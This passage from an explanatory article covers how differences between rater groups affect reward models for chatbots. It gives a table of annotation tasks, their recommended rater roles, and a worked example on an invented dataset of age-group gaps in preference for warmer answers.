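| Task | Recommended role | Difference that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of an answer | Extension | Each group's distance from the developer's choices |
| Medication dosage | Evidence about facts | Each group's error rate |
| Offensiveness | Evidence about a community's views | Gap between groups, multiplied by the error in their shares |
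| Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | Authority | Whether each group had its fair share of raters |

If the developer is entitled to choose the tone of answers, a 4-point gap between groups in their preference for warmer answers isn't unfair, though it may mean that one group misunderstood the instructions. For questions about medication dosages, an even mix of two groups would be a poor compromise if one of them is usually wrong.

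If raters hold authority, a group can't be left out because its difference from other groups is small or undetected. Excluding people whose choices match everyone else's wouldn't change the reward model, but the remaining raters could no longer claim to represent the public. People who distrust size thresholds are right in this case, although their argument doesn't depend on detecting a difference either. The size of a gap would still show how far the final decision is from what each group wanted.

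Real prompts don't always fit one row of the table. For example, the choice between a secular and a religious condolence is partly about tone and partly about whose beliefs the chatbot treats as normal. Coyne suggests splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own raters and instructions. This costs more but would let a developer apply a different standard to each question.

### A short list, filled in

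An invented dataset has 1,000 raters, 800 of them under 40 and 200 aged 40 or over. Each rater chooses between a warmer and a cooler answer in 40 randomly assigned pairs, ten on each of four topics. Choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, and the developer has set the smallest gap of interest at 4 points.

| What to report | Invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Numbers of raters and ratings | Under 40: 800 people, 32,000 choices. 40 or over: 200 people, 8,000 choices |
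| Gap, with 95% interval | 53% against 47%, or 6 points (3.3 to 8.7); 0.24 in log-odds (0.13 to 0.35) |
| Share of variance | 0.2% for single choices, 2.3% for people's average rates |
| Spread across topics | Distress 18 points, health 8, travel 0, work −2 (each ± 3.4) |
| Expected change in margin, 80/20 instead of an even mix | 0.07 on average, 0.22 on distress |
| Expected change in behaviour at λ = 0.4 | 4 points more warm answers on average, 13 on distress (70% instead of 57%) |

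The last row assumes that training is ideal, that the model starts out giving each answer half the time, and that the answers are otherwise equal. A developer who has trained both versions should report the measured change beside it. The intervals account for variation from drawing a new sample of raters, but not from using new prompts.

The overall gap is real, but it may be below the threshold because its 90% interval starts at 3.7 points. The gap on distress is clearly above the threshold. The gap on travel is negligible, and the result on work is inconclusive because the 90% interval runs from −4.8 to 0.8. Balancing the age groups only on distress would remove about three quarters of the average tilt and require replacing 7.5% of all labels, compared with 30% for balancing them on every topic.
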